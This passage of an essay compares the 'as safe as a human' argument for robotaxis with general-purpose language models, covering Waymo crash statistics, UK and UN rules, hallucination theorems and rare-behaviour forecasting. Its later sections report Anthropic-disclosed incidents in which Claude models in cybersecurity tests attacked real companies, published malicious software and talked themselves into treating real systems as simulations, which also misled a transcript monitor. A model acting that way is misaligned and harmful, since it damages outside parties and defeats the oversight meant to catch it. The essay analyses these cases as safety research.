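The ability to correct every car centrally weakens this objection if the company keeps improving its software, but doesn't remove it, because an update can also spread a new fault to every car at once, as happened with Waymo and school buses. The parity argument therefore works better as a claim about how much risk to accept than about how to check that risk.

### Which human should a machine match?

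"As safe as a human driver" could mean several things. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that the American average includes drunk drivers, speeders and people in old cars. Alcohol played a part in 28% of deaths in the figures he cites. The average death rate also varies by state, from 0.51 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina.

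The choice of human benchmark can matter a great deal. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and account for 28% of deaths. Sober drivers then cover 98% of the miles and account for 72% of the deaths, so their death rate per mile is 73% of the average. A machine that matched the average would be about 36% more dangerous than a sober driver.

British law sets the higher standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording resembles existing criminal law, in which driving is careless if it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Courts apply that test to one driver's conduct on one occasion, whereas the new Act uses it to set a level of safety for a whole class of vehicles.

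Under the Act, a vehicle drives safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Neither test requires perfection or complete data. The company behind an authorised vehicle takes responsibility for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the system's driving. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full regulatory system into effect in the second half of 2027, and brought forward permits for small passenger pilots to spring 2026.

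The United Nations rules that many countries use to approve vehicles contain a more concrete version. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It says that the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a slower vehicle cutting in ahead, it sets a threshold. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters the lane, the time left before impact is more than

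v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a short delay. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

An inspector can test this without a list of every vehicle that might cut in, but the formula covers only one named situation. A broader draft UN regulation would apply to automated driving systems in general and rely heavily on a safety case and audits of the manufacturer. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle regulations, which had scheduled a vote for June.

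Under the human standard, a maker can have gaps in its training data but is still responsible for mistakes that no careful and competent driver would make. The parity argument tends to leave out this advantage. If a car brakes hard for a bus painted on a wall, its maker can't excuse the mistake by saying that the training data contained no murals, because a careful driver would not have braked.

### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

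The best evidence on outcomes concerns Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage. Waymo staff and their co-authors have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles. The first found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile, as Jang recounts. The second divided the crashes into 11 types and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

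Waymo publishes crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It compares them with a benchmark, the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in those areas. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

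| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
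| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The totals in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals here cover only chance variation in Waymo's counts, not error in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The figures count all crashes, regardless of fault. Kai Williams read the federal reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. This may be why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it.

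An independent comparison also favours Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked at 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

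Some of the more detailed results are uncertain because they rest on few crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes. They had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later figures are more informative, with nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

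### Does the benchmark flatter the machine?

The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, less than a fifth of that. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues also include Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's benchmark reflects its cars' driving in the denser parts of the city, where crashes are more common.

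The choice of benchmark can change the size of Waymo's advantage considerably, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Waymo's rate for all reported injuries is 0.67 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' human rate across all their cities is 1.49, with no allowance for unreported crashes. This comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that human drivers might never have reported, yet Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

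Empty cars are another problem, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. Jang estimates that among crashes above a certain severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars from all companies injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

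Empty cars affect how often a crash injures someone, but not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result. Empty cars can also be a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues note, although extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it.

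Neither comparison uses the careful and competent driver of British law. In simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It can't easily turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and mentions that those drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

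### Too few fatal crashes to compare

The evidence for robotaxi safety is weakest on deaths, even though the case for robotaxis often rests on saving lives. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos in 50 million miles of driving. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of recording none.

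Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo has three crashes in the category of serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. That limit is rough because the company leaves a crash out of the category until it has the police report. If none of the three was fatal, the record would be strong evidence of a lower rate of fatal crashes, since a fleet at the human rate would have only a 0.25% chance of having none. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be weak, since that fleet would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

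With numbers this small, a single crash can affect the result. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, regardless of who caused the crash, so a death like this would count against the company if its comparison covered Dallas.

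Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system would prevent many of the deaths that people cause. The simulations can't reveal deaths that only a machine would cause, because they start from crashes involving human drivers.

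### Do good averages make completeness unnecessary?

Waymo's crash record, like Kalra and Paddock's test miles, reflects the risk from conditions missing from the training data. If such conditions had been causing many serious injuries on the streets where Waymo drives, the company could hardly have had three serious crashes instead of 58. Waymo can show this without complete data, so the parity argument succeeds here.

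The record doesn't show that the data are complete, since the missing conditions could be harmless or very rare. It also covers only the driving that Waymo counted. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so we can learn little from the 82% reduction in injury crashes about the danger that led California to order the cars off freeways in November. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones on Highway 101. The figures also combine many versions of the software, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

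Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case, and later uses the crash averages as a check rather than as proof. A company most needs this earlier evidence when it enters new conditions, and part of that evidence is whether its data cover them. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can move to Minneapolis without taking another road test, even if they drive poorly on snow at first, but a company that moves a whole fleet there needs grounds for confidence before it snows, and its Phoenix crash record can't provide them.

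## Does the argument apply to general-purpose language models?

A general-purpose language model has no operational design domain (ODD), because the company that releases it doesn't know what people will ask it to do. A company that moves its robotaxis from Phoenix to Minneapolis at least knows which city they are entering. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. It accepts any text, and if developers connect it to tools, it can also run programs and use websites.

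This strengthens the argument's first premise, that the conditions are unbounded. People can ask for anything they can put into words, and some of them look for gaps on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Snow falls regardless of how well a car handles it, but someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it. A condition that was extremely rare last month may therefore be common this month. Good–Turing estimates don't account for this because they assume that the frequencies of conditions stay the same.

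The second premise, that the data are finite, still holds, but it matters less for ordinary conditions. A model trained on much of the public web has probably been trained on descriptions of wheelchairs, burst water mains and traffic breaks. But its data are harder to check for completeness than a car's, because the model has no fixed use that a reviewer can compare the data with.

The third premise, that data don't justify conclusions about conditions they don't cover, is weakest in mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, and to a construction in which the equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. No dataset contained these answers. Mathematicians can also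 check a proof line by line, so their confidence in it needn't depend on the model's training data. The premise is much stronger for facts that follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

For such facts, Kalai and Vempala turned the premise into a theorem about calibrated models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible but false statement. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability on average.

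Their example is posts about who ate what, where and when. The reasoning runs:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is roughly the probability that the next true post will contain a new fact.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give new statements, taken together, about that much probability.
3. Nothing in the data distinguishes the new statements that are true from those that are false.
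4. False ones are vastly more numerous, since each lunch could have been thousands of other lunches. Nearly all the probability goes to them.

With 99% confidence, this gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of facts, H the number of possible false statements of the same kind, and n the number of training documents. Suppose a model learns from a million such posts and half of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else. If the model is perfectly calibrated and F/H is negligible, at least 49.3% of the posts it generates will be false. This holds even though every training post is true.

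Here the missing mass measures how often the model will produce something new and false, not how often it will encounter something new. The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. It also doesn't explain all invented facts. Book and article titles usually appear many times in training data, so the theorem's minimum rate of false references is low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

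In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen only once in training. When they deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

### The option of saying "I don't know"

The original theorem has no questions in it, and the model can't decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number N of training examples. If each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from many, then with 99% probability

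error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration. Birthdays have 364 wrong answers. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With only a million examples, the guarantee drops to 7.7%.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by writing that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formula measures that 20% as a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the data mention 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. A fifth of the people appear once, but they account for only 20 of the 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The error rate also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the data mention them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people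 will get more wrong answers.

The bound applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Reiter's database program behaves the same way under the open-world assumption. Gaps in the data therefore don't force a system to make false statements if it is allowed not to answer.

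"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says when it doesn't know. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

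The published successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests this on 4,326 factual questions with four frontier models from late 2025. As a precaution against errors, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the precaution raised all four models' average scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. But with stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models were so overconfident that without the precaution they scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

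### Does the bound rule out discovery?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They found that, under the same assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone can't prevent this while the model keeps producing new statements.

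That assumption is the weak point, because it treats a chemist's educated guess like a random string of symbols. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that it leaves almost no probability for true statements that are missing from the data, so a model that satisfied it could discover practically nothing. They replace it with a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make plausible without settling. If a candidate that the model proposes is true with probability γ on average, the model makes

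γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every falsehood from the frontier. At γ = 0.5 it makes one discovery per falsehood, and at γ = 0.2 it makes one for every four.

The researchers then trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied how many training facts appeared only once. Models trained on more of these facts consistently made more discoveries, as judged by results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Data with more one-off facts are further from complete, but in these experiments they were also more useful, at least where someone could check the proposals. A developer who removed rare facts to make the data look more complete might make the model less capable.

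### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The bounds concern the average rate of false statements. Developers also worry about behaviour so rare that it never shows up in testing, such as giving instructions for a weapon. They typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast such behaviour from a small test.

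A model's response varies each time someone sends the same query, so even a query that it nearly always refuses has some small probability of working. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations, suggests that for many distributions

ln(1/Q(n)) ≈ C / nᵏ

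when n is large. The researchers estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolate.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful response, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of this probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 100,000 will elicit a harmful response about one time in 60, and the riskiest in a million about one time in 15. The developer would probably have seen no harmful responses during the test.

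Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

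They also generated 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of them. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, rising to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

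In these experiments, the method made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, without needing a list of conditions. But someone has to name the behaviour first, and future queries have to come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model. They suggest running the forecast continuously on real traffic, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in the queries, though it could still lag behind a sudden change.

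### Real systems that models took for simulations

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show what can happen when conditions differ from those the developer assumed. The company was testing its Claude models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner.

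Anthropic described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) and the fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026 |
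| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that it was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

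Anthropic's first review found such behaviour in six of 141,006 test runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one case.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it changed its view after further experiments. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. When researchers reran the incident with clearer signs of a real system, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

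Missing data are part of the explanation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in one. The company had also never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Each element was familiar but the combination was new, as with Koopman's portable stop sign.

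They are only part of the explanation. Opus 4.7 correctly identified a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

One experiment counts against a strict reading of the third premise. Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and trained one version on a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. In some such tasks, the goal is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting that. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The extra training helped in situations that differed from the training tasks.

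Testing the improvement is difficult. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In every such case, the newer models' output had first correctly identified the environment as simulated. A robotaxi company can test its cars on real streets with a safety driver, but nobody can responsibly let a model attack a real company as a test. However many tests the developer runs, they will therefore lack the most important condition, a real environment.

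### Do usage policies work like an ODD?

Developers publish usage policies that prohibit purposes such as fraud and weapons development. Unlike an ODD, these policies don't limit the conditions in which a system is used, so they don't rule out questions that the training data covers poorly. Someone who asks in good faith about a rare drug interaction is within the policy, but the model may have learned nothing reliable about it.

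The boundary is also harder to enforce than a robotaxi's. A developer sees mostly text, and a fraudster can present a scam as a training exercise for bank staff. Developers therefore use classifiers, which are separate models that detect prohibited requests or actions. Anthropic switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the tests, and found that the ones used with a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Another classifier, from its coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, probably because the research model's attack looked like a normal exercise. Classifiers, like the detectors for unfamiliar road scenes, can miss what resembles something permitted.

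Restricting what a model can reach is closer to fencing off a mine. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but neither the company nor its partner had checked that they were. Isolation is also impractical for a general assistant, whose users want it to browse websites and send emails, but it suits narrower products better. A customer-service model that can only look up orders and refund up to £50 still accepts any text, but a strange request can't make it do much damage.

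### Thresholds based on consequences

The safety frameworks of several large developers name severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and require stronger safeguards once a model's capabilities pass a threshold. Like the safety analysis by Burton and his co-author, these frameworks start from harms, so nobody has to list every prompt that might lead to them.

Relative completeness depends on probability as well as severity, and a capability threshold mainly addresses severity, because it is based on what the model could help someone do. It doesn't give the probability that the model will do it in use. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could estimate some of that probability for named behaviours, although 50-fold errors would make it hard to show that the total is below a limit.

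Less-than-catastrophic harms can also go unnoticed. An Anthropic monitor that reviewed transcripts mainly for catastrophic sabotage would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets apply the same idea on a small scale to everyday errors, with a higher penalty where a mistake would do more harm. They consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because these depend on the problem, the application and the user. The developer often can't tell whether a user will rely on an invented acronym, which is usually harmless, or an invented weight limit for a lift, which could kill someone.

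### Is there a comparable human licence?

Society licenses people for particular kinds of work, such as practising medicine or flying aircraft. No human licence covers the range of a general-purpose model, which gives medical, legal and engineering advice to millions of people. Passing a professional exam is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person, for the same reason as with the driving test.

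In practice, the licensed person often remains responsible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* recounts that lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research containing cases that a language model had invented. This works if the professional has the ability and time to check the output. It works less well for an agent that acts alone for hours, as the Claude models did for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

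The British standard of a careful and competent driver applies to language models better than the licence does. A human security tester who had to find an email provider and register an account to publish malicious software would probably have realised that the exercise had become real. Anthropic made much the same point in July. That standard allows for gaps in training data, but a developer can't use them to excuse an attack that a careful professional would have stopped.
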